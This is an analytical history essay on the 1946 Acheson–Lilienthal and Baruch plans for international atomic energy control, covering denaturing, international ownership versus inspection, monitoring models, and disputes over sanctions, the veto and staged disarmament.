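The consultants were less sure what to do about a suspicious site that the authority had no right to enter. The authority might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then request access from the government concerned, though the government could presumably refuse. The consultants expected such cases to be limited, because they thought a state could hide a single plant but not the whole effort from mine to bomb. The Soviet programme gives this view some support, since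 American officials already knew of it, and its existence would have been a violation under the proposed rules. But proving a violation to other governments is harder than believing that one has occurred, and the consultants had only sketched the court procedure.

Some part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The report did not propose punishments for violators. Baruch added those later.

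### The strategic balance and a seizure

In 1946, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States. Barnard and colleagues thought other countries could either trust America's peaceful purposes or start secret projects of their own. The authority would therefore build similar plants in other countries. Its charter would include a systematic plan for spreading plants and stockpiles so that no country had too many, which the consultants called a strategic balance.

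The authority would have to choose host countries for strategic reasons rather than by where people most needed power, which would have an economic cost. The host could still choose the site within its borders. The consultants suggested competitive bids for the licensed reactors, so that countries short of coal, oil and water power could outbid others for them.

The authority could not defend its plants if the host country tried to seize them, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on what would happen after a seizure.

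Suppose country A expels the authority's staff and seizes everything on its soil, perhaps a uranium mine, a plutonium reactor, an enrichment plant and some stocks of material. It has no bombs, because no country may own any once the plan is in full operation. The authority will have kept the stocks as small as it reasonably could, and they will be mostly denatured or too dilute for weapons. Country A must therefore make or purify its explosive material and build weapons from it. Barnard and colleagues estimated that it would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to significantly influence the outcome of a war.

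Countries B and C learn of the seizure at once. They have similar plants and stocks on their own territory, so they can seize those and start making bombs too, or act against A by other means before it has any. A year later, A has little or no lead and has united its rivals against it. If A's leaders foresee this, they have little reason to seize the plants.

The estimate of a year is open to doubt. It refers to bombs in militarily important quantities, and A might have a few much sooner. American commanders in 1946 were already relying on a very small stockpile. A could also design its weapons and make the parts that contain no uranium before the seizure. That would break the rules but be much easier to hide than a mine or a reactor.

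The balance would also protect countries unequally. Barnard and colleagues promised security to the major powers, but a small country with no plants would have to hope that a country with plants would act on its behalf. Americans would also have to let the authority build a plant like Hanford in the Soviet Union. The consultants could answer that the Soviets would build one anyway, and that an international staff inside it would at least notice if the government took it over.

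### Denaturing

The case for letting countries run power reactors depended heavily on denaturing. Barnard and colleagues claimed that no known method could make an effective atomic explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They doubted that anyone would find such a method, and were certain that nobody would without a very major scientific effort. Removing the denaturant would take considerable skill and complex plants, though not on the scale of Oak Ridge or Hanford. They warned that new developments might change this.

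The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and people soon began to argue about how much safety denaturing offered. They had little information because the technical facts were secret. Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists, and twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board of consultants, signed a statement dated 9 April. An online archive keeps the statement with the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

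The twelve wrote that control based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that the consultants had never claimed it could. They also acknowledged that in some cases a denatured explosive would still work in a bomb, though much less effectively. A country without the plants to remove the denaturant would probably need one to three years to build them and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, while a country that already had them would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise to rely on denaturing for a delay of even a year unless other countries could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

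The plants that remove a denaturant are of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, and the authority would run such plants in several countries. If A seized one, it would already have the kind of plant needed to purify denatured uranium. Whether A would still need the year or more that the consultants estimated would then depend on how small the stocks were and how quickly it could adapt the plant.

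Denatured uranium, now called low-enriched uranium, is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238. Nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further, but a country with an enrichment plant can do that with less work than starting from ore. Low-enriched uranium is therefore safe only where there are no enrichment plants.

The uranium-238 causes a second problem, because some of it turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. The consultants had written that a safe power reactor would make no new explosive material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium. This is wrong for a reactor burning denatured uranium, because the denaturant is uranium-238. Chemists can extract the plutonium without separating isotopes.

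According to Nuclear Policy 101, the consultants assumed that plutonium made in power reactors would in effect denature itself. In such a reactor, some of the plutonium becomes plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which together can make up as much as 40 per cent of the total. These isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons. In a bomb as primitive as the one dropped on Nagasaki, the neutrons could start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would lose most of its explosive force. But weapons designers had already thought of improvements that might overcome this, such as a hollow core, and had left them out of the first bombs as too risky. Some of the scientists who advised the board therefore knew in 1946 that denatured plutonium might be usable in a bomb. Tests in the late 1940s showed that the improvements worked.

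Tracers and small research reactors would remain safe even if denaturing fails, because they involve so little material, but power reactors would not. The authority would have to either run all the power reactors itself, which comes close to the total monopoly the consultants wanted to avoid, or let countries run them and rely much more on inspectors, whom the consultants did not trust to do the job alone. Leasing the fuel makes the second option somewhat safer, because the authority would still own the fuel and could demand it back. A country that kept the fuel would give the same warning as one that seized a plant, though other countries would have less time to respond.

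### Other objections

Critics also doubted that controlling uranium would be enough. People were quoting a high official who expected materials as common as clay to yield atomic energy before long, and the drafters of a bill then before Congress had written that too little was known about the technical facts to support political action. Barnard and colleagues replied that physicists understood the relevant reactions well, and that a control system had to work only for the next decade or two. If another material turned up, adding it to a working system would be easier than setting up the system had been. The twelve scientists repeated in April that they could foresee no way to release atomic energy without uranium.

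The consultants were right about bombs but less accurate about geology. They believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only under very special conditions, so the authority would have only a limited area to watch. Later discoveries of ore made that expectation unrealistic.

Many Americans had a more basic objection. Nic Lewis, the Los Alamos historian, tells Summerscales that controlling uranium was not very controversial in the United States, but that giving up the bombs and sharing secrets with the Soviet Union was. The consultants answered that the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years whatever the government did, and that international control would at most end it sooner.

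They also expected people to call the plan too idealistic or too radical, as they had been inclined to themselves. They replied that it was time to put some professed ideals into practice, and that the bomb was radical too. Neither reply shows that the plan would work. Their better argument was to ask doubters to name an alternative and to report that they had found no tolerable one.

The strength of that argument depends on how dangerous a world of atomic rivals would be. Nuclear Policy 101 presents the consultants as exaggerating the danger by assuming that whoever struck first would win. An earlier report by Manhattan Project scientists, the Jeffries Report, had compared the situation to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square. The comparison fails if a country can protect enough of its weapons to strike back, since an attacker then has much less to gain. This criticism has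 the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 1946 could be sure that weapons would survive a first strike. But the consultants used similar reasoning in their own design, expecting countries to leave the authority's plants alone because any country that seized them would soon face rivals with the same weapons.

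## International ownership against inspection alone

The consultants wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants because they did not believe inspectors could make nationally run plants safe. Whether they were right depends on how much power an international body needs over a plant, and the proposals of the 1940s included four levels of power.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who owns the plant | Who runs it | What the authority can do if something looks wrong |
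|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The authority | The authority | Change or stop the work |
| Management without ownership | A country or company | The authority | Change or stop the work, within its agreement with the owner |
| Licensing | A country or company | A country or company | Refuse or withdraw permission |
| Inspection alone | A country or company | A country or company | Report it |

The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, proposed international ownership for dangerous activities and licensing for most of the safe ones. They also wanted inspection, which they called a vital component of any system, but they objected to relying on it alone.

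Baruch's advisers soon moved away from international ownership of the mines. Wu recounts that Searls, a mining engineer on the delegation, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium, and that mining companies lobbied Baruch against the idea. One executive told him that an international administration would upset wages and be tremendously difficult to manage. Another adviser, Hancock, pointed out that some mines produced uranium only as a by-product, and that a country whose economy depended on such a mine would not hand it over. Hancock preferred more inspection and less ownership. Acheson told him that the Russians would never accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not settle the matter.

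Baruch's team chose the word "dominion" for the authority's relation to raw materials, which left open what it would own. The UNAEC then stated in its first report that the authority need not own mines or ore still in the ground. In its second report, of September 1947, the commission was stricter about everything after mining. It held that nobody could be secure if governments or individuals had property rights in uranium, nuclear fuel or dangerous plants. The international agency would own these as a trustee for all the countries that signed the treaty, but the treaty would closely limit what it could do with them, so it could not freely sell the material or move it elsewhere.

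### The case for ownership

The argument that Barnard and colleagues made for ownership has four premises:

1. Countries that run dangerous plants have a motive to cheat.
2. Inspectors cannot reliably tell honest from dishonest use of the same plant.
3. Good scientists will not serve as police.
4. If only the authority may run such plants, finding any other plant proves a violation.

The consultants thought fear alone could lead a country to cheat on an agreement it had freely signed. A government that suspects its neighbour of running a secret programme has reason to start its own, even if neither wanted to break the agreement at first. The consultants also expected countries to compete for uranium more fiercely than they already did for oil. But governments would have much less reason for suspicion if each could see that the others were complying, so the premise about motives depends on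 how much inspectors can find out.

The consultants took advice on that question from a committee of Manhattan Project experts. They concluded that somebody would have to control every stage on every route from ore to weapon, because outside control of any one stage could fail. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors if a country ran it. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

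The consultants also thought that inspectors who only inspected would fall behind. Inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government that discovered a new method of enrichment would have every reason to hide it. This was another reason for the authority to do its own research, which would also make the jobs more attractive. They feared that pure police work would attract the kind of men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, whereas a growing technical enterprise could recruit as well as the airlines did.

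The premise about recruitment has turned out to be the weakest. The International Atomic Energy Agency was later founded to promote and check civilian atomic work, and in 1972 Wu described its inspectors as professionals in the difficult business of keeping track of nuclear material. People evidently will make a career of inspection, but it is harder to say whether they could keep up with a government's best scientists, which was the consultants' more serious worry.

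The last premise is the strongest, but strictly it depends on a ban on national plants, not on international ownership. A treaty that closed every enrichment plant in the world would also make any such plant a violation. The consultants needed an owner because they wanted the electricity and the radioactive materials, which required somebody to run the plants. For this premise, managing the plants without owning them would have worked equally well.

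Inspection alone could provide some of the advantage of international ownership, because if countries must declare all their plants, an undeclared plant is a violation too. But a country with lawful plants has a lawful reason to buy uranium, order special equipment and train engineers, and it can secretly send some of each to a hidden site. Under an international monopoly, it would have no lawful plants of its own to explain these activities.

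### What a measurement error can hide

Known plants are also a problem, as an example shows. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the 1946 documents, though the Nagasaki bomb did contain about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Suppose a country runs a plant that separates 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. Inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out, and their estimate of the year's balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 10 kilograms. If the operators secretly take 6 kilograms, the inspectors will on average find 6 kilograms missing. Even if the operators take nothing, random error will make at least 6 kilograms seem to be missing in about 27 years out of 100.

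The inspectors must decide how large a gap justifies an accusation:

- If they accuse the country whenever 6 kilograms or more seem to be missing, they will accuse an honest country about one year in four. They will also miss half of the real thefts of 6 kilograms.
- If they wait until 20 kilograms seem to be missing, they will accuse an honest country only about one year in 44. But they will catch a theft of 6 kilograms only 8 per cent of the time.

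Better instruments or a smaller plant would make theft easier to detect. At a plant making 100 kilograms, an error of 1 per cent is only 1 kilogram, so a theft of 6 kilograms would be obvious. Measuring more often would help less, because a scale that reads slightly high does so every time. At a large plant, inspectors may therefore have only a discrepancy to show other governments, and the operators could plausibly call it an error. An unauthorised plutonium plant, by contrast, would be evidence of a violation without any measurement of its output.

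The authority's own plant would have the same measurement uncertainty of 10 kilograms, though. It would be safer mainly because its staff would not be working for a government that wanted a bomb, though the host government might recruit some of them. Barnard and colleagues partly answered this problem by proposing that the authority choose the plant's layout, isotope separation method, audit system, staff and site to make theft easy to detect. An inspector who arrives after a country has built a plant has to accept its design. Licensing falls in between, because the authority can demand design changes before it gives permission. But Wu observes that the consultants seem to have given little thought to a black market in bomb material, which could draw on an international plant as well as a national one.

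### Objections to ownership

An authority that owned every lawful plant would still have to search for unlawful ones. When Acheson's committee first saw the plan, Conant and Groves made the related complaint that it played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to make changes, but Wu finds that the final report still took a negative tone on inspection.

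The consultants hoped that control of the uranium would leave little else to search for. They also expected the authority to pick up clues through its ordinary work. For example, it would learn about demand for power from its electricity business, and a secret enrichment plant would raise that demand. But their confidence that no country could hide a whole bomb programme depended on access for the authority's geologists, and a government that refuses to let inspectors move freely is unlikely to admit geologists either. International ownership leaves inspectors less to search and makes their findings easier to interpret, but it still requires governments to let them in.

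International ownership would also intrude on a country's economy, especially a planned one. A government that decides centrally which mines to work and which factories get electricity would have to share those decisions with the international authority. The consultants would have let the host country distribute the electricity from the authority's plants, but the authority would still have run the plants. As Wu reports, Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and argued that it would lead the control body to interfere in the internal life of states.

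Baruch replied that every treaty takes away some sovereignty and that countries freely sign treaties because they benefit. This is true, but Gromyko was objecting to how much sovereignty this treaty would take. The UNAEC's second report gave a better reply by requiring the agency to agree with each government on matters such as where in the country to put a plant and what to pay for ore. Having 300 inspectors question the staff of a single plant would interfere in a country's internal life too. Ownership intrudes heavily at a few sites, while inspection alone intrudes at every site where a country does atomic work. It is not obvious which would be easier to bear in a planned economy, but American mining companies also disliked international ownership, so communists were not alone in objecting to it.

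The Soviet Union also had reason to expect that Western countries would dominate the authority. Only Poland had abstained with it on the UNAEC's first report, and an authority with similar voting would usually have sided with the United States. The authority's experienced engineers would have come mostly from the countries that had shared the wartime bomb project, since no others had run nuclear plants.

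The consultants' answer was an international staff and a charter that fixed how to spread the plants among countries. The UNAEC's second report likewise left that decision to the treaty, so that a majority in the agency could not vote to put all the plants in friendly territory. But no treaty could settle every later decision, such as which mine to expand or whose reactor to approve first, and a permanent minority would have had to trust the majority on those. An inspectorate could have been just as Western, and its inspectors could have made unfair accusations, but it would have had much less power because it could not have withheld a country's electricity.

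### How much monitoring a country can accept

The 1946 debate was mostly about whether inspectors could see enough to detect violations. Inspections can also reveal information that makes the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to explain how these two problems together can prevent an agreement.

In the model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A would rather reward B for not arming than pay for an arms race or a war. In slightly simplified form, B can be persuaded to keep the agreement if

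δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where:

- λ is the chance that B's secret work succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the chance that A detects the work if it has not yet succeeded;
- S is the value that the agreement saves, which A can use to reward B;
- G is what B gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished;
- k is what a period of secret work costs B;
- δ is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for slightly less.

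The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and δ = 0.99, B will keep the agreement if A has at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting its work. If the weapon gave B half the gain (G = 30), an 11 per cent chance would be enough. A weapon as powerful as the atomic bomb therefore calls for unusually good monitoring.

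Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If monitoring had no other effects, B could always meet it by opening up further, however tempting the weapon, because both sides would save the expense of arming. This contradicts the consultants' belief that no system of inspection could withstand national rivalry.

But inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it, and they may include spies. As B opens up, A's prospects in a war improve, until A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. B's security therefore limits how open it can be. If that limit is below the minimum openness A needs, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

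Two things determine whether there is room between the minimum and the maximum. One is how easily outsiders can tell military work from civilian work. Between the world wars the great powers could limit large warships without inspectors, because spies could see what the shipyards were building. Atomic plants are much harder to judge from outside, since the same plant can serve both purposes. The other is how many unrelated secrets inspectors would come across. Atomic energy is a more favourable case here, because its plants are large, few and mostly separate from the rest of the armed forces, so an inspector inside an enrichment plant learns little about tanks. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on producing bomb material to be easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because a state can do that work quickly at many military bases and disguise it as work on ordinary explosives.

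The risk of inspection depends on the country as well as the technology. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is riskier for a state that controls its press and puts the relevant plants under military control. The Soviet Union of 1946 was an extreme case. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who wrote that the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of its real condition as one of its greatest assets, and especially wanted to hide how weak the war had left the country. McCloy wondered whether the American plan might open up Soviet society, which he saw as a benefit, but Soviet leaders had most reason to fear that outcome.

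A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that a country is building a bomb. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the access to help overthrow its government.

The model assumes that A may miss cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating, so it leaves out the problem in the plutonium example. With false alarms, A would sometimes punish an honest B, and the agreement would be worth less to both. The risk of false alarms strengthens the consultants' case for taking large plutonium plants out of national hands. An authority that ran those plants would have known what happened inside them without sending inspectors into a government's own factories. But its staff would still have had to travel through the rest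 of the Soviet Union to look for hidden plants, and they would have seen much of what Stalin wanted to conceal.

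## Baruch's changes: punishment and the veto

The consultants designed an authority that would warn governments of a violation, but they did not propose how governments should respond. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, they left this out deliberately, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Wu attributes their silence to the view that the question was outside their role. Conant had told them that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on something so political. Bernard Baruch thought a warning was not enough and made punishment the centre of the American proposal.

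### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman named Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, two days after the consultants finished their report. Baruch was 75 and had advised presidents of both parties. Truman and Byrnes wanted him mainly because Congress trusted him. Many members were reluctant to share atomic information abroad, and any treaty would need the Senate's consent. Wu recounts that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had stated in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement without Congress's consent.

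Baruch's reputation made him useful but hard to overrule. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he thought it would reduce him to a "messenger boy", and he was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his own views would count. Truman and Baruch later disagreed about how much power Truman had given him. He served from 6 April 1946 to 4 January 1947, according to a note with Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*.

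Baruch chose his advisers largely from business. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope was a former newspaper editor. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves during the war, was the scientific adviser. Baruch asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants because he thought scientists argued about politics as inflexibly as they argued about science.

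### How Baruch and Truman settled the terms

Oppenheimer went to Baruch's home on 5 April to explain the report. Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Russian system of the day. Oppenheimer wanted to make an honourable proposal and so find out whether the Russians were willing to cooperate. He also had great faith that Americans would act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules. Hancock did not share that faith, and called this "the crux of the issue before us". He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and he doubted that America would have fought even with official proof.

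Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed penalties when they met Baruch's delegation to discuss them. Wu thinks they considered sanctions unworkable in the politics of the time. Lilienthal conceded that their plan was only a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch estimated that the plan would give three months to a year of warning, and he expected new technology to shorten that period. The source of his estimate is unclear.

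Baruch wanted to use the talks to seek disarmament in all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be "a serious mistake". Wu suggests that once Baruch was confined to atomic energy, he wanted its controls to be as strict as possible.

Truman approved both the penalties and the ban on the veto. The file number of his memorandum to Baruch, in the State Department's document collection *United States policy at the United Nations*, dates it to 7 June. Baruch had written to seven senior officers for advice on 24 May, but the replies from Eisenhower, Nimitz and Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, come after the memorandum in the collection, so they probably arrived too late to matter. The officers also disagreed with each other. Leahy wrote that only fear of punishment would make people want to comply, and that a majority of the Security Council should be able to authorise retaliation with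 atomic bombs. Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable.

Baruch gave his speech on 14 June. Six days later a reporter asked Truman about the veto, and Truman endorsed "all the provisions which are in it", according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1946). Some of his officials still had doubts. Doyle (1946), an assistant in the State Department, advised Acheson around the end of June that it was unwise to take up enforcement yet and that the talks should keep to what an authority would do.

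### The report and the speech compared

The table sets the report by Barnard and colleagues beside Baruch's speech.

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines | The authority owns or leases the deposits and runs the mines | The authority has "dominion", in a form that varies with the deposit |
| Survey of raw materials | The authority's geologists survey the world continuously | The same, but as one of the authority's earliest tasks, before anyone plans production |
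| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Private industry | Companies may do safe work under their government's licence | As little interference as possible with existing companies, once controls are in place |
| Denaturing | Makes licensed power reactors acceptable | Needs safeguards too, and the public has overestimated it |
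| Punishment | None proposed | Certain penalties for five violations |
| Veto | No change proposed | No veto to protect a violator |

Baruch kept much of the rest of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, including the authority's monopoly on weapons research and a distinction between dangerous and safe work that could be revised after new discoveries. His changes on mines and industry pleased American companies, but those on punishment and the veto affected the other great powers far more.

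### What Baruch demanded

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties, "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", for five violations:

1. having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. having or separating material fit for a bomb illegally;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the authority owns or has licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to its terms.

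Baruch left the nations to choose the penalties. Punishment would have required a vote, although Williams (2005) describes it as automatic in *The Quick and the Dead*. The American delegation proposed in July that the Security Council decide how to respond to violations. No single government could have blocked punishment, but a majority could still have decided to do nothing.

Baruch's demand about the veto was also narrower than it sounds. He asked the permanent members to give it up only where a country had broken its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. They would have kept it for everything else, including an invasion with ordinary weapons. Even without a veto, the UN Charter required seven of the Security Council's eleven votes for a substantive decision. The Charter already made a country involved in a dispute abstain when the Council voted on a peaceful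 settlement, but a permanent member involved in the dispute could still veto sanctions or force.

The American delegation held that this change left the Charter's principle of unanimity intact, because states would accept the limit freely by signing a separate treaty. Leahy had more bluntly called the change a repeal of the veto on one problem. In December, Gromyko still maintained that the plan violated the Charter, as Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune.

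Some supporters stated the demand on the veto more broadly than Baruch had. The United Nations (1946) recorded a Mexican amendment under which the unanimity rule would have "no relation" to the authority's work. A 1948 lecture in *Atomic Energy Control* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine) likewise described the American demand as covering all matters of atomic control. Under the American proposal of July, the authority would have made its own administrative decisions. The Council would have enforced the authority's rulings on lesser matters by procedural votes, which were already exempt from the veto.

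### Baruch's argument and Acheson's objection

Baruch argued that governments' earlier promises to give up weapons and war had failed because nobody guaranteed them. He probably had in mind the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war without setting any penalties. He also thought that if punishment required the consent of all five great powers, a guilty one could veto its own punishment.

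His third argument was that the warning would be too short for a long debate. That is a better argument for giving the Council a deadline than for removing the veto, because casting a veto takes little time.

The United States had taken the opposite position a year earlier. Wu quotes the historian Ruth Russell, who found that American officials, while negotiating the Charter, looked for a way to let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let anybody order American forces into an unknown future war without its consent.

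Acheson objected that the new clause would achieve nothing against a great power, because the only punishment available was war. A veto in the Security Council would not stop countries that were willing to fight, and a majority vote would not make unwilling ones do so. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, and the columnist Walter Lippmann made the same objection. *Walter Lippmann, Strategic Internationalism, the Cold War, and Vietnam, 1943-1967* (Wasniewski, 2004) calls Lippmann the preeminent columnist of his era. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that UN delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic", although most of the American press liked the speech.

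Baruch had suggested one punishment short of war. The United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with German leaders at Nuremberg. But the Allies could try those men only because they had already defeated and occupied Germany.

### A small state and a great power

The clause's effect would have depended on who broke the rules. During the drafting of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, one member of the group imagined the ruler of a small country called Ruritania seizing an atomic plant. While he was still trying to make a bomb, the other countries would go to war against him with ordinary weapons and attack the plant first.

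If Ruritania instead builds its plant in secret, the authority has to find it first, but the case is otherwise much the same. If no permanent member wants to protect Ruritania, the Council can act under the Charter as it stands, and removing the veto adds nothing.

The clause would matter if Ruritania had a powerful ally. Suppose that ally is the Soviet Union, which would vote against an embargo but would not fight to prevent one. The Soviet vote would block the embargo under the Charter, but seven other members could impose it under Baruch's treaty. Acheson's objection does not cover this case, which was plausible because many Americans expected violations to come from the Soviet Union or its allies. Willing countries could have imposed an embargo without the Council, so the clause's main benefit would have been to bind countries that preferred to stay out.

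Now suppose that the Soviet Union itself builds the secret plant. It cannot veto the Council's decision, and a majority votes to punish it. An embargo may not stop a government determined to have a bomb, so the other countries must then decide whether to fight the much larger Soviet army. They have no more soldiers than they had before the vote, and Hancock's doubt about whether Americans would fight over a violation still applies.

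The vote might still have helped in law. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a secret plant is not an armed attack, so a war to destroy the plant would have been hard to justify without a decision by the Council. But in July the American delegation had suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" more broadly, to include some of the steps that lead to one. Countries could then have acted against the plant in self-defence without any change to the veto. The Soviet Union might have disliked that just as much, because each country could have judged for itself when those steps had begun.

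If the United States had been the violator, the countries that supported its plan would have had to vote to punish it and then find a way to do it, which they were even less likely to manage.

Baruch's delegation had not decided what weapons to use against a violator when it put the problem to senior officers on 22 August, ten weeks after the speech, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stock of bombs in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this, and thought that either a United Nations force should hold the bombs or nobody should have any. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a country would gain more by making one and using it. But a member of Baruch's staff pointed out that there would be very little warning of an attack if bombs still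 existed. General Cabell suggested dividing the parts of the bombs among several powers, but this would have given each of them a veto again, since it could refuse to hand over its parts.

### Majority rule and world government

Gromyko opposed the veto clause from the start. In July he called it wrong, "and perhaps fatal", to abandon unanimity among the permanent members. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, objects that a majority would have made the decisions and that the United States clearly had the majority.

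The numbers support this objection. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have needed five of the Council's eleven votes to block a punishment, and on atomic energy it could count only on its own vote and Poland's. To punish the United States, the Soviet Union and Poland would have needed five of the other eight members to join them. The Americans did offer to give up their own veto rights, and The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, credited them with setting an example, but they were much less likely to need the veto on this subject.

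Even a country that kept the rules could have had reason to fear a majority, because not every violation was as plain as having a bomb. Wilful interference with the authority's work is much easier to dispute. The Soviet government might have kept a geologist out of a closed district to hide something unrelated to uranium, and a majority could have treated this as an international crime.

Some Americans also valued a veto when it protected them. At the August meeting Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee, which advised the Security Council and represented its permanent members, check whether the conditions for disposing of the American bombs had been met. He saw it as an advantage that this would preserve the veto, and Eberstadt thought the suggestion was very good.

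Baruch dismissed "narrow sovereignty" in his speech, and his authority would have had some of the powers of a government. It would have run an industry, issued licences and sent staff into every country that signed the treaty. But Baruch did not propose to give it an army or any power outside atomic energy, so member countries would have had to carry out the punishments themselves. Eberstadt's United Nations force with its own bombs would have been much closer to a world government if a majority could have ordered it to attack a great power. Without such a force, punishment of a great power could hardly have been certain, but neither Congress nor Stalin was likely to accept one.

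## Stages: who gives up what first

Even if the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on what the authority would own and how to punish violators, they would have needed years to put the system into effect. During those years, each side would have had to give something up before knowing whether the other would do its part. The Americans did not want to disarm before controls were working, and the Soviets did not want to open their territory while the Americans still had the bomb. This sequencing dilemma can prevent an agreement even when both sides would prefer the finished system to an arms race.

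### The American order

Wu recounts that the consultants' first draft said little about stages beyond placing a survey of raw materials at the start, and that Acheson's committee insisted on more. Bush pointed out that the United States had rapidly demobilised and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, the Soviets would be militarily superior. Acheson wanted to use the early stages to find out whether other countries would cooperate, and to go no further if they showed bad faith. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, so that Americans could see where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, but they expected somebody else to write the section if they refused.

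In the last part of their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard and colleagues separated the steps that had to come in a fixed order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. They fixed only the starting point, which was that the authority must find and control the raw materials before it could make progress on anything else. Baruch kept that starting point and put the weapons at the end. The combined order was roughly this:

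1. **Talks.** The United States tells the other delegations enough atomic theory for them to understand its proposals.
2. **Raw materials.** Governments ratify the treaty, and the authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. **Plants.** The United States hands over plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the authority builds others abroad. It receives the technical information for each task as it takes the task on.
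4. **Weapons.** Once the whole system works, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Stimson had suggested nearly the reverse in September 1945, starting with a halt to bomb production. Gromyko's counterproposal of June 1946 also put disarmament first.

Barnard and colleagues believed that the order of the later steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. They were right about this, but it made the order look like a detail for negotiators, when Soviet acceptance was the harder problem. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would still have atomic plants on its own soil and be in a favourable position. This was a good argument to put to Congress, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse.

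Nobody set a date for ending bomb production. Acheson wrote in his covering letter, which Wu quotes, that the plan did not require the United States to stop when it made the proposal or when the authority began work. The government would decide later, based on the country's security and the state of the world. In his speech, Baruch offered to stop American production once a control system was in "effective operation" and the treaty had set punishments for violations. He also said the country was ready to "proscribe and destroy" the bomb if the world joined in a pact to do so.

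Some American officers understood the offer more narrowly. According to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Admiral Turner said at the 22 August meeting that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Ridgway thought the United States should dispose of its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves had worked out that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

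Hancock noted that the United States could not be the only judge of whether other countries had met Ridgway's condition, so the treaty would have to say exactly what the conditions were and who would decide. Eberstadt suggested dividing the last stage so that the United States would first hold the bombs in trust, a United Nations force would hold them later, and finally they would be destroyed. Hancock expected to need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks, but Wu finds that the American position never became much more detailed than the consultants had left it.

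### Wallace's objection

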